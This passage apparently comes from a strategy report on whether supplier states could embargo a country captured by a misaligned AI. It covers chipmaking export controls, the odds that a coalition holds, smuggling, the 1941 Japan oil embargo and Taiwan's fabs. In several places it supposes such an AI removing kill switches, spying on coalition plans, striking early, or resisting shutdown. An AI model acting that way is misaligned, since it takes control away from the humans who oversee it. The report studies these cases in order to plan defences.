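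Dylan finds a different explanation for each event. The United States would not have imposed its own controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials learned of the shipments. The number of machines had surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive in person.

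The most telling evidence concerns why the United States did not impose its own controls on ASML's machines from the start, an option that one former official called a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked about this, former officials mainly said that President Biden valued cooperation with allies, and some feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

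This is good but not conclusive evidence that the Dutch threat had little influence. A government may value an alliance partly because it needs the ally's machines, even if its officials never think of this as fear.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has useful leverage over a leading power only under three conditions:

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
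3. The middle power can withstand escalation, over the same goods or in other areas such as finance and defence, for as long as it needs to.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues instead that the Dutch hold the most important lever in the contest over AI. It points out that they gave up billions of dollars in sales to China because they assumed America was a reliable partner, an assumption that now looks weaker. Dylan accepts that the Dutch could do the United States serious harm, but the interviews give reason to doubt that they would be willing to bear the response.

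The talks tested whether the Dutch could resist American pressure, not whether they would join an embargo. The record on joining is more encouraging, since the Netherlands did restrict its most valuable company at a real cost, though slowly and under pressure.

### How American law reaches Dutch machines

Export controls usually apply to goods leaving a country's own territory. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. It covers these goods because their makers use American technology, software or tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a US Commerce Department regulation. Each version of the rule covers particular goods going to particular countries, companies or uses.

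The version for chipmaking equipment dates from December 2024. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* sets out its test, which a machine can meet simply by containing a part from a plant that relies on certain American technology. The reasoning for an ASML machine runs like this:

1. The machine contains ordinary computer chips that control its motors and sensors.
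2. The fab that made those chips used American tools.
3. The chips therefore count as a product of American technology, and the machine contains them.
4. The United States can require a licence before anyone sends the machine to China.

Almost every fab in the world uses some American tools, so almost every chipmaking machine could fall under the rule. The December 2024 version exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but it covered ASML machines re-exported from other countries. For the October 2023 step, America used a related power. It normally claims control over a foreign product only if American parts make up at least a set share of the product's value, usually 25 per cent. For certain ASML machines, it cut that minimum to zero, so one American part was enough.

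A foreign company that ignores these rules risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers. Losing those suppliers would stop ASML's EUV production, because its light sources come from San Diego. If the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to the United States and ASML lost its American suppliers as a result, American fabs could keep using the machines they had, but ASML could not build more for anyone.

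These rules would make an embargo against a captured China easier to hold together. The United States could order ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron to stop selling to China, even if their own governments hesitated. So far it has used this power cautiously. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced fabs in China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so.

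The MATCH Act, the American bill that would ban such servicing, is meant to close this gap. The office of Senator Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, says (2026) allies would have 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department applied the controls to their companies itself. Casteels reports that the Dutch sent a delegation to Washington to lobby against the bill but made no threats of their own. A House committee approved the bill in April 2026, but it was still not law by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review, U.S.-Mexico Trade Rules Face Renegotiation* (2026). The three governments therefore still had different rules on servicing nearly four years after the first American controls.

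### If the United States were the captured country

An AI that controlled the American government would control these legal powers too. It could forbid ASML to deliver machines to South Korea, for example, and punish any bank that helped pay for them. Outside governments could tell their companies to disobey. The European Union tried this in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran and applied many of them to foreign firms. It forbade European companies to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway because they had far more business to lose in America.

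Companies might well choose differently if their governments believed that an AI had seized the United States. But the AI would still have the factory in San Diego, the chip design software and the American tools, and it could withhold them whether or not anyone obeyed American law. It might also learn the coalition's plans early, since American agencies collect a great deal of financial and internet data and American companies store files for many foreign governments.

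The outside states would also lack a leader. The United States organised the controls on China, and no other country has comparable legal reach. The EU could not simply take over, because each member state decides its own export controls. Casteels notes that Washington prefers to deal with the member states one at a time. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence. China would have to join the coalition or at least stay neutral, even though most of the other members had spent years restricting its chip industry.

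In one respect the suppliers would be better placed than the Dutch were in 2023. ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung would only have to stop delivering. They would not need to persuade the AI of anything, so the weakness of their threats would matter less. Dylan's second condition would also be easier to meet, because a company's lost sales are small compared with the danger of an AI takeover. The third condition would still be the hardest to meet, because the suppliers would have to withstand whatever the AI did in response.

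### Bargaining before a capture

An essay in Forethought's newsletter, written after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, describes how middle powers could try to gain leverage over the United States while humans still govern it. The essay raises the concern that an America with superintelligence could end up producing 99 per cent of the world's output.

Under the plan, states such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe would keep sending chips to the United States. In return, they would get American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get similar access. They would strengthen their position by hosting American data centres, investing in AI companies and building up their own industries. If the United States refused them access, they would sell chips and equipment to China instead.

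Kill switches would enforce the deal by letting the allies destroy American data centres if America withdrew their access. Developers would also design superintelligence to refuse any order to crush the middle powers. The author says selling chips to China is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, and admits that an AI that really could not be turned against other states might require America to give up military and political control for good.

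**Objections to the plan.** The turn to China may not be credible. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that even a much milder common effort would provoke the United States. Washington could attach conditions to sales of AI chips, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs or use its security ties to discourage members. Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their place in the chip industry as leverage at all, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. If they did switch sides, they would become just as dependent on China. Chatham House warns that countries that align with one superpower have little room to manoeuvre if its priorities change.

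The United States has already shown that it can withhold AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its best models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later.

The middle powers might also fail to stay united. A reader of the essay asked whether they would instead make separate deals with the United States, which could offer South Korea good terms and isolate the rest. Their response to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, gives some reason to doubt their unity. Japan and South Korea joined early, but the EU did not sign until June 2026, after France had opposed it. Brookings also cites a draft letter in which the US State Department tells signatories they cannot belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting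 expectations. The draft doesn't name China, so it could also apply to a bloc of middle powers. According to Chatham House, such groups work best when members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline.

Middle powers may also have little time to act. The essay predicts that they will lose leverage the longer they wait, as the United States pulls ahead. Anton Leicht, a researcher interviewed on the podcast High Variance, thinks they may have only a few years.

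The design safeguard would not survive a capture, because the AI in a captured country is misaligned. Kill switches could still be useful, since they would disable chips the country already had, which an embargo doesn't affect. But an AI in charge of a data centre could look for the switch and remove it. The essay also mentions putting data centres where other states could easily attack them, which would avoid this problem. Supplying chips in return for AI would create another danger, because it would put American AI systems inside the governments that might later have to impose the embargo.

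### How many suppliers have to refuse

How united a coalition must be depends on whether its members sell different essential inputs or the same product. If a chip factory needs five inputs to run, each from a different country, any one of those countries can stop it by refusing to sell. But if five countries all sell oil, and each could expand its sales to meet the captured country's whole demand, the embargo fails if even one keeps selling.

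Let *n* be the number of suppliers and *p* the probability that each refuses to sell for as long as necessary. If they decide independently, the chance of a complete cutoff is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* when every supplier is indispensable
- *p*^*n* when the suppliers are interchangeable

If suppliers are indispensable, a cutoff works as long as one of them holds firm. Five such suppliers, each with an independent 0.3 probability of holding firm, would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If suppliers are interchangeable, all of them must hold firm, so five with a probability of 0.9 each would succeed with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Unreliable indispensable suppliers can therefore be more effective than reliable interchangeable ones.

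The Netherlands, Germany or the United States could probably cut off the supply of EUV machines alone, because each makes parts that the others cannot. For immersion DUV machines, the Netherlands and Japan would both have to refuse. Oil suppliers are nearly interchangeable, so almost all of them would have to refuse. In November 1935 the League of Nations restricted trade with Italy, which had invaded Ethiopia, but left out oil, partly because the United States was not a member and could have supplied it. American oil sales to Italy rose, and Italy completed its conquest the following May.

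An embargo on several goods has several chances to work. Suppose a country needs machine parts from one supplier, which has a 0.5 chance of joining the embargo, memory from two interchangeable suppliers (0.8 each) and fuel from ten (0.9 each). If the suppliers decide independently, the chance of a complete cutoff is 0.5 for the parts, 0.64 for the memory and 0.35 for the fuel. The chance that the country loses at least one of the three is 1 − 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.65, or about 0.88. But the three losses would have very different effects. Without machine parts, for example, the fabs would eventually stop but the data centres would keep running.

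**When suppliers influence one another.** These calculations assume that each supplier decides independently, which is unrealistic because all of them would see much of the same evidence, face the same AI and watch what the others did. The next table varies only how closely the decisions are linked, with each supplier's average probability held constant.

| Suppliers | Independent decisions | Decisions partly linked by shared evidence | All decide alike |
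|---|---|---|---|
| Five indispensable, 0.3 each | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Five interchangeable, 0.9 each | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

For the indispensable suppliers, the middle column assumes a one-in-four chance that the evidence is convincing. Each supplier refuses to sell with a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. For the interchangeable suppliers, the column assumes a four-in-five chance of convincing evidence, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.54. When one refusal is enough, linked decisions make a cutoff less likely, because suppliers tend to fail to refuse together, so the figure of 0.83 for the indispensable suppliers is probably too high. When every supplier must refuse, linked decisions make a cutoff more likely, so the figure of 0.59 for the interchangeable suppliers is probably too low.

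Indispensable suppliers may also each wait for another to refuse to sell, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every supplier gains *b* if at least one refuses, and each one that refuses loses *c*, where *c* is less than *b*. A supplier that refuses gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one that sells gets *b* only if another refuses. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others keep selling is *c*/*b*. If every supplier refuses with the same probability, the chance that nobody refuses is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)) for *n* suppliers. When the loss is half the gain, that chance is 25 per cent for two suppliers and 42 per cent for five. A single supplier would always refuse, since it could not rely on anyone else. Having more indispensable suppliers can therefore make an embargo less likely, unless they agree to share the loss.

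Sellers of interchangeable goods are each tempted to keep selling, because the captured country will pay more to those that remain as others withdraw. But a seller that stays might not be able to meet the whole demand. If four of five equal sellers stop and the fifth cannot expand, supply still falls by 80 per cent, which may be enough to starve the country of that good.

A coalition is also less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If five interchangeable suppliers each have a 0.9 chance of holding firm in any one year, independently of each other and of earlier years, the chance that all five hold firm for three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21.

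### What refusing would cost

ASML's business in China shows what a supplier might lose. ASML expects a fifth of its revenue to come from China, which is roughly €6.5 billion a year based on total revenue of about €32 billion in 2025. Other Dutch and European firms would share the loss, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly within the EU. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) reports that some people in Europe already want looser controls so ASML can sell more to China.

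A coalition of rich countries could easily compensate ASML with €6.5 billion a year, but other losses would be harder to cover. TSMC, Taiwan's largest company, earned about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from North American customers. If it refused to supply a captured United States, it would lose most of its existing business, at least until other buyers took the chips. The damage might also outlast the embargo. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj warns that founders may avoid a country that forces its companies to give up customers.

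The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that cost strongly affects what states will embargo. Russia was a small customer for most chipmakers, and the United States, the EU, Japan and others restricted chip exports to it within days. But several EU countries kept buying Russian gas for years because replacing it was expensive. Outside states might stop selling advanced chips to a captured country well before they stopped buying its oil and rare earths or selling it cars.

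A government would have to decide whether to cut off supplies while still unsure whether an AI had captured the country and threatened everyone else. If it were certain, almost any of these losses would seem acceptable.

### Disagreement and delay

An AI could capture a country without a visible event like the invasion of Ukraine. The country's ministers might still hold press conferences and deny that it had been captured. Some outside states would believe an AI had taken control, while others would think the government was simply aggressive, or would treat the claim as an American or Chinese accusation against a rival.

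Suppose a supplier thinks the capture is real with probability *q*, and that an embargo would cost it *c* in either case but bring it a benefit *b* only if the capture is real. Refusing to supply is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. A supplier whose costs are a tenth of the benefit should act once the probability passes 10 per cent, while one whose costs are four-fifths of it should wait for 80 per cent. The countries that trade most with the captured country would therefore tend to need the strongest evidence. If each supplier provides something the country needs and can't get elsewhere, the embargo could begin as soon as the least sceptical one acted, but if suppliers are interchangeable, it would have to wait for the most sceptical.

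Suppliers might disagree about whether an AI secretly directs a government, since governments and companies disagree even about facts that are much easier to prove. In 2026 the American government and ASML disagreed over whether a single EUV machine, the size of a bus, might have reached China. False alarms would also make suppliers more sceptical. In 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. France and Germany refused to support the war, and no such weapons were found.

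Even states that agree on controls can be slow to impose them. About 15 months passed between the first American controls, in October 2022, and the Dutch decision to revoke ASML's licences, in January 2024. If a captured country's compute stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as the yearly supply of AI chips has done lately, it would more than triple in 15 months. The MATCH Act's 150-day limit would make the delay much shorter, but the stock would still grow by almost half in that time.

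A slow embargo also gives the country time to stockpile. ASML's shipments to China surged in late 2023 because Chinese buyers knew the controls were coming, and an AI expecting an embargo would do the same. The controls on Russia came quickly partly because American and European officials had spent months preparing them as Russian troops gathered at the border. Outside states could prepare for a capture by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify an embargo, and by allowing customs officers to hold shipments of advanced chips and machines for a few weeks while governments examined the evidence. If the alarm proved false, suppliers would have delayed some sales rather than lost them.

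## Smuggling, retaliation and conquest as ways round an embargo

Premise 4 of the argument from dependence is that the captured country could not get round an embargo. Other countries have tried to. China and Russia have bought restricted chips through middlemen, China has withheld minerals to make other governments back down, and Japan responded to an oil embargo in 1941 by invading the oilfields. These countries all had human governments, so they are only analogies for what a captured country might do.

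### Smuggled AI chips in China

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China in 2023. Independent entrepreneurs ran most of the smuggling, but CNAS expected larger schemes as the Chinese state came to care more about AI. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

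Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. For chips leaving legal supply chains, the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave roughly 530,000. For sales inside China, they multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each might sell and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000.

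The two results are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some cases appear in both calculations and the assumed detection rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

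Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That markup would discourage a business that needs to make a profit, but an AI that controlled a national treasury could probably afford it.

Smuggling on this scale could keep a captured China's compute stock from shrinking. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of that stock, China has about two million, and would lose 200,000 a year at a loss rate of 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 480,000 in 2025. A captured United States would start with roughly 12 million, so at the same loss rate the same amount of smuggling would replace only two-fifths of its losses. Neither country could keep pace with the outside states by smuggling, since all the chips smuggled into China so far amount to about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

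A total embargo would be harder to evade than current export controls, under which companies in third countries have often been able to buy chips legally and divert them afterwards. Governments that feared an AI takeover would also search more cargo and check buyers more closely. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the United States certify chip distributors, require approved shippers and trace consignments with digital waybills. It also concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because smugglers combine several methods.

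### Western chips in Russia

Russia mainly needs ordinary chips for missiles, drones and radios. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics used customs records to track Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", a list of chips and other parts its weapons need. In the first ten months of 2023 it imported about $8.8 billion of them, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Bloomberg counted about $1.7 billion of chip imports in the first nine months of that year, including $1.2 billion from American and European manufacturers. Many shipments passed through dealers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

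When prices rise, the dollar value of imports falls less than the quantity. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters charged Russia 87 per cent more for controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, but raised prices elsewhere by only 9 per cent. If prices rise by half, a 10 per cent fall in spending means a 40 per cent fall in quantity (0.9/1.5 = 0.6). The controls therefore probably reduced the quantity of goods Russia imported by more than the dollar figures suggest, although its factories kept making missiles.

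### Why machines leak less than chips

Chips are easier to smuggle than lithography machines because they are small, sold in the millions, and work as soon as they are plugged in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 AI chips into China in 2025. Lithography machines are large and need setting up before they work, and ASML sold only 48 EUV machines worldwide that year, few enough to track one by one.

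A smuggled machine would also need engineers to install it and spare parts for years afterwards, so the smugglers would have to keep their route open. Individual parts are easier to obtain than whole machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype partly with components from older ASML machines. But a working fab can't wait months for a missing part, as a prototype can.

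Smuggling would therefore work much better for maintaining a stock of compute than for running a chip industry. An embargo on chips alone would leak badly, while one on chipmaking machines and their servicing would probably hold for as long as the few companies that make the machines complied.

### What a captured country could withhold

A captured country could answer an embargo by refusing to sell the outside states what they need from it. The table lists what a captured United States or China could withhold. The timings are inferences from how quickly buyers use up each product.

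| Captured country | What it could withhold | When outside states would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cloud services, AI models and dollar payments | Within hours or days |
| United States | LNG and helium | Within weeks or months, as reserves ran down |
| United States | Spare parts for aircraft and weapons | Within months |
| United States | Chip design software, etching tools and EUV light sources | Over months or years, since existing copies and machines would keep working |
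| China | Rare-earth magnets and older chips | Within weeks |
| China | Ingredients for medicines | Within months |
| China | Batteries and solar panels | Over months or years, since installed ones would keep working |

In Forethought's plan for middle powers, American companies become less willing to cut a country off as it uses more of their AI, because its business is worth more to them. This protection would disappear in a capture, because lost sales would not deter the AI. Outside states would also have to stop using any model the AI might control, even if the service stayed available.

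China showed in 2025 how fast a counter-embargo can work. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the company's chips. Within a month, Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico because it lacked the chips. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow shipments again. In an embargo on a captured China, the Netherlands would have to withhold EUV machines for much longer than those seven weeks.

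A mutual cut-off would hurt the outside states more if they lost goods they use up every day while the captured country lost goods that last. An embargo takes years to reduce the captured country's stock of AI chips, but a carmaker without magnets can stop production within weeks. Retaliation could therefore lead the outside states to resume supplies (month *H*) before shortages halt the AI's programme (month *S*).

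The relative size of the two economies also matters, because the trade between them is a larger share of the smaller one. Suppose that trade is worth 5 per cent of world output. If the captured country produces a quarter of world output, the trade equals 20 per cent of its economy and about 7 per cent of everyone else's. If it produces nine-tenths, the trade equals less than 6 per cent of its economy and half of everyone else's. The coalition would therefore lose its advantage if it waited until the captured country had the larger economy.

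A cut-off would also hurt some members far more than average. Canada, for example, sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. An AI could offer such a country an exemption, which could cause disputes among the other members.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

In 1941 Japan imported over 90 per cent of its oil. CIMSEC, an American forum on naval affairs, says 85 per cent of those imports came from the United States, while *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) gives 75 to 80 per cent.

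President Roosevelt tightened the restrictions gradually. In July 1940 he banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some kinds of scrap iron, and over the next few months he added all scrap, steel and copper. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, he froze Japan's American assets, so Japanese importers needed official permission to spend their dollars on oil. Record says Roosevelt intended to let some oil through and tighten the "noose" now and then. But officials at the State Department and the Treasury refused every application. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) recounts that the Dutch government-in-exile also stopped selling oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

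Japan had been stockpiling. It imported 37.1 million barrels in 1940, according to CIMSEC, more than it used. Estimates of how long the reserve would last varied:

| Who made the estimate | When | How long the oil would last |
|---|---|---|
| American officials, as Roosevelt told the British ambassador | July 1941 | 12 months |
| Teiichi Suzuki, Japan's chief economic planner | September 1941 | Until June or July 1942, even with strict civilian rationing |
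| Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister | November 1941 | About two years for military use |
| Record, looking back | 2009 | 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, less in a major campaign |

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, less than five months after the freeze, to keep the American fleet away while it conquered South East Asia. It attacked before its oil ran out because it needed fuel for the campaign and its naval position was about to get worse. Record reports that Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from 70 per cent of American tonnage in 1941 to 30 per cent in 1944. They doubted they could win a long war but thought waiting would only reduce their chances.

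The conquest supplied Japan with oil for a while. Dutch and British crews had wrecked many of the wells, but Japanese engineers repaired them, and by 1943 the region produced about three-quarters of its pre-war output. According to Financial History (2020), tankers carried about 1.75 million barrels a month to Japan in August 1943. American submarines then concentrated on the tanker routes, and by October 1944 the flow had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month. By April 1945 almost nothing arrived. In *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, American air planners expected refining to be another weakness, judging that Japan could get ample crude from the Indies but had little spare capacity to turn it into fuel.

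Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war, and about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) summarises two long-accepted explanations of how the freeze on Japanese assets became a de facto embargo. Irvine Anderson blamed bureaucratic confusion, while Jonathan Utley blamed Dean Acheson, the official in charge of the frozen funds, for acting on his own. Both thought Roosevelt wanted sales to continue. A wire report from August 1941, *Embargo on Oil* (Papers Past), is consistent with either explanation. It announces that Roosevelt has stopped oil exports to Japan, then explains that his order only limits some petroleum products to their pre-war quantities.

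In *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (2013), McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate a different account. Marc Trachtenberg accepts later evidence that Roosevelt authorised the full embargo, and argues that Roosevelt knew it would probably lead to war. In Trachtenberg's view, Japan still hoped to avoid war in autumn 1941 and offered to leave southern Indochina if the oil resumed, but the United States insisted that Japan leave China too. David Kaiser replies that Japan had already decided in early July to expand southwards, whatever the risk, so the embargo did not force it to. Dan Reiter thinks Roosevelt hoped to deter Japan. The historian Akira Iriye, in *American reaction*, stresses Roosevelt's wish to stop Japan attacking the Soviet Union.

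The dates support Kaiser on one point. Japanese leaders met on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, and concluded that they would need the Indies' oil even if taking it meant war with America. But they kept debating for months, and their falling oil reserves gave them a deadline. The embargo probably had more effect on when Japan attacked than on whether it expanded. It also left Japan to choose between fighting and giving up its empire. An AI that would be shut down if it gave in would have even less reason to do so.

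### What an invader would gain in Taiwan

Oil wells are much easier to repair than fabs. A captured country that seized Taiwan's fabs would need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, and the cooperation of thousands of Taiwanese engineers.

The fabs' owners may also be able to switch off the machines. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* relays a May 2024 Bloomberg report that the two companies had ways to disable their most advanced equipment if China invaded Taiwan. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* adds that ASML had assured the Dutch government of this, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to judge the risk. All of this comes from anonymous officials and insiders. The reports do not explain whether a machine stops when it receives a command or when it loses contact with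 its maker. This matters because an invader could cut the network cables first.

If it invaded Taiwan, a captured United States would be much closer to running the fabs than a captured China would, because it makes more of the missing supplies itself, above all design software and EUV light sources. Either invader would gain any finished chips in Taiwan's warehouses, and perhaps some of the wafers already in production, which take about three months to complete.

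An invader could also benefit if the fabs never worked again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that China might attack simply to deprive the United States of chips. For a captured country, destroying the fabs could greatly extend its lead in compute. In the earlier example, a captured country with 75 of the world's 100 units of compute loses its lead in half a year if outside states add 100 units a year. If destroying Taiwan's fabs cut that growth to five units a year, the lead would last about four and a half years.

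Some writers argue that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, an idea the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in 2001. On this view, China would not risk the factories that its own companies depend on, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the same factories. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen the first deterrent by threatening to destroy the factories if China invaded.

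Critics reply that China claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, so losing the fabs might not deter China. American export controls have also stopped TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose. As TSMC builds more fabs in Arizona, the United States may have less reason to fight for those in Taiwan.

An embargo on a captured country would weaken the shield further, because fear of losing Taiwan's chips can only restrain a country that still receives them. Once Taiwan joined the embargo, the AI could destroy the fabs without losing any supply of its own.

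### Whether an embargo would provoke an early attack

A captured country that expects to grow stronger has a reason to avoid war. An embargo could instead give it a reason to attack, because its share of the world's compute would begin to fall while its army was still intact.

An embargo is safer if it starts before the country is strong enough to break it. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the AI has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its aims if it waits and a 30 per cent chance if it attacks now, so it waits. If an embargo cuts the chance from waiting to 20 per cent, the AI does better to attack. The embargo has halved the AI's chance of success, from 60 to 30 per cent, but it has also started a war. If the coalition had acted earlier, when an attack had only a 10 per cent chance, the AI would have kept waiting.

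A captured fragile state could do little against a large coalition, except perhaps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A captured United States or China would already have nuclear weapons, so there may be no safe time to begin an embargo against either. Record concludes from Japan's case in 1941 that economic sanctions can amount to an act of war. He also stresses Japanese pride and fear of humiliation, which an AI might not share. It might accept a long siege if it expected to survive, but calculation could also favour an early strike as strongly as pride did for Japan.

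### Partial and gradual embargoes

A milder embargo might avoid provoking an attack. In the same example, if a partial embargo cut the AI's chance of success by waiting to 40 per cent, the AI would still not attack, because attacking gives it only a 30 per cent chance. The outside states would avoid a war but would have to accept a higher risk of eventual defeat.

Before the freeze, the United States had deliberately tightened its restrictions on trade with Japan gradually. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explains that a full oil embargo might have pushed Japan into the Indies before America was ready to fight in two oceans. Other oil producers had also refused to join unless the United States promised them military help. Bacon thought the two years gained had strengthened the American position month by month. Japan used those years to stockpile oil,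 but it gained less from them because American shipyards could build much faster.

With AI, the captured country might gain more from the delay. American controls on chips for China began as a partial embargo that limited performance, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the limit. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee that officials had recognised the problem by December 2022 but did not tighten the limit until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion and included many of these chips.

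It is also hard to stop a partial embargo from becoming a complete one. In 1941, Roosevelt's officials turned his limits on oil exports to Japan into a full embargo, and he let it stand when reversing it might have looked like a retreat. If outside states want to start with limited measures, restricting lithography machines and servicing would be better than restricting fuel. Those restrictions would be harder to evade, and they would weaken the country's chip industry without putting a time limit on its army's ability to move.

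## How fast countries have replaced lost imports

Premise 5 of the argument from dependence is that the captured country could not replace its lost imports in time. *Onshoring* means building the domestic capacity to make what a country used to import. Ordinary states have tried it after wars, embargoes and trade disputes. South Korea replaced one imported chemical within a year, while China has been trying to make its own advanced lithography machines for more than 20 years.

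All these states relied on human engineers, so they show how fast a captured country could replace lost imports without AI speeding up the work. They also all kept importing some goods, which a total embargo would prevent.

### The four tasks of onshoring

A country that wanted to make chips with no foreign help would have to do four things:

1. Build the plant, including its clean rooms, power supply and pipework.
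2. Raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work, to a useful level.
3. Copy the machines inside the plant.
4. Copy the suppliers that provide parts and materials for those machines.

Building the plant is the most predictable task. Exyte, a German company that builds chip plants, estimates that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and builders have less practice.

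A high yield is harder to achieve because errors accumulate. If each of a thousand steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only about 37 per cent of the chips survive (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Engineers have to find out which steps are ruining chips. Much of what they learn is tacit skill, which people pick up by working beside someone who has it and rarely write down.

Most onshoring projects only have to build the new plant, because they can buy its machines abroad. A country under a total embargo would also have to make the machines and replace their suppliers, unless its stocks of machines and parts lasted long enough.

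If the country works on every missing item at once, the slowest one determines *R*, the month in which adequate home-made replacements arrive. A country that replaces 49 items in two years but needs 12 years for the fiftieth has to wait 12 years. It also can't start raising a machine's yield until it has the machine.

The more items a country has to replace, the less likely it is to have them all ready in time. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) counts up to 300 inputs to chipmaking and more than 50 classes of equipment. Suppose each of 50 items has an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready within five years. The chance that all of them are ready is only 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰), compared with 86 per cent for three items. The 8 per cent is probably too low, because a country that is good at making one precision machine is likely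 to be good at making others.

### Synthetic rubber in wartime America

The best example of fast onshoring is American synthetic rubber. Japan's conquest of South East Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 per cent of the United States' natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026). The country made fewer than 4,000 tons of GR-S, its main synthetic rubber, in 1942, about 182,000 tons in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. By comparison, it had used 780,000 tons of natural rubber in 1941.

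The first synthetic rubber unit at Institute, West Virginia, started production less than ten months after construction began, with nearly 7,000 men working around the clock. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes how the government took control of about 51 plants while companies and universities shared their patents. Field puts the cost at $700 million for construction and about $2 million a day for operation, or just over $2 billion in total, roughly as much as the atomic bomb.

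GR-S is a synthetic rubber made from three parts butadiene to one part styrene. German companies already made the same rubber, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights to it through a patent exchange. American factories already sold styrene, but none made butadiene in bulk, so how soon the country could mass-produce GR-S depended on how soon it could make enough butadiene.

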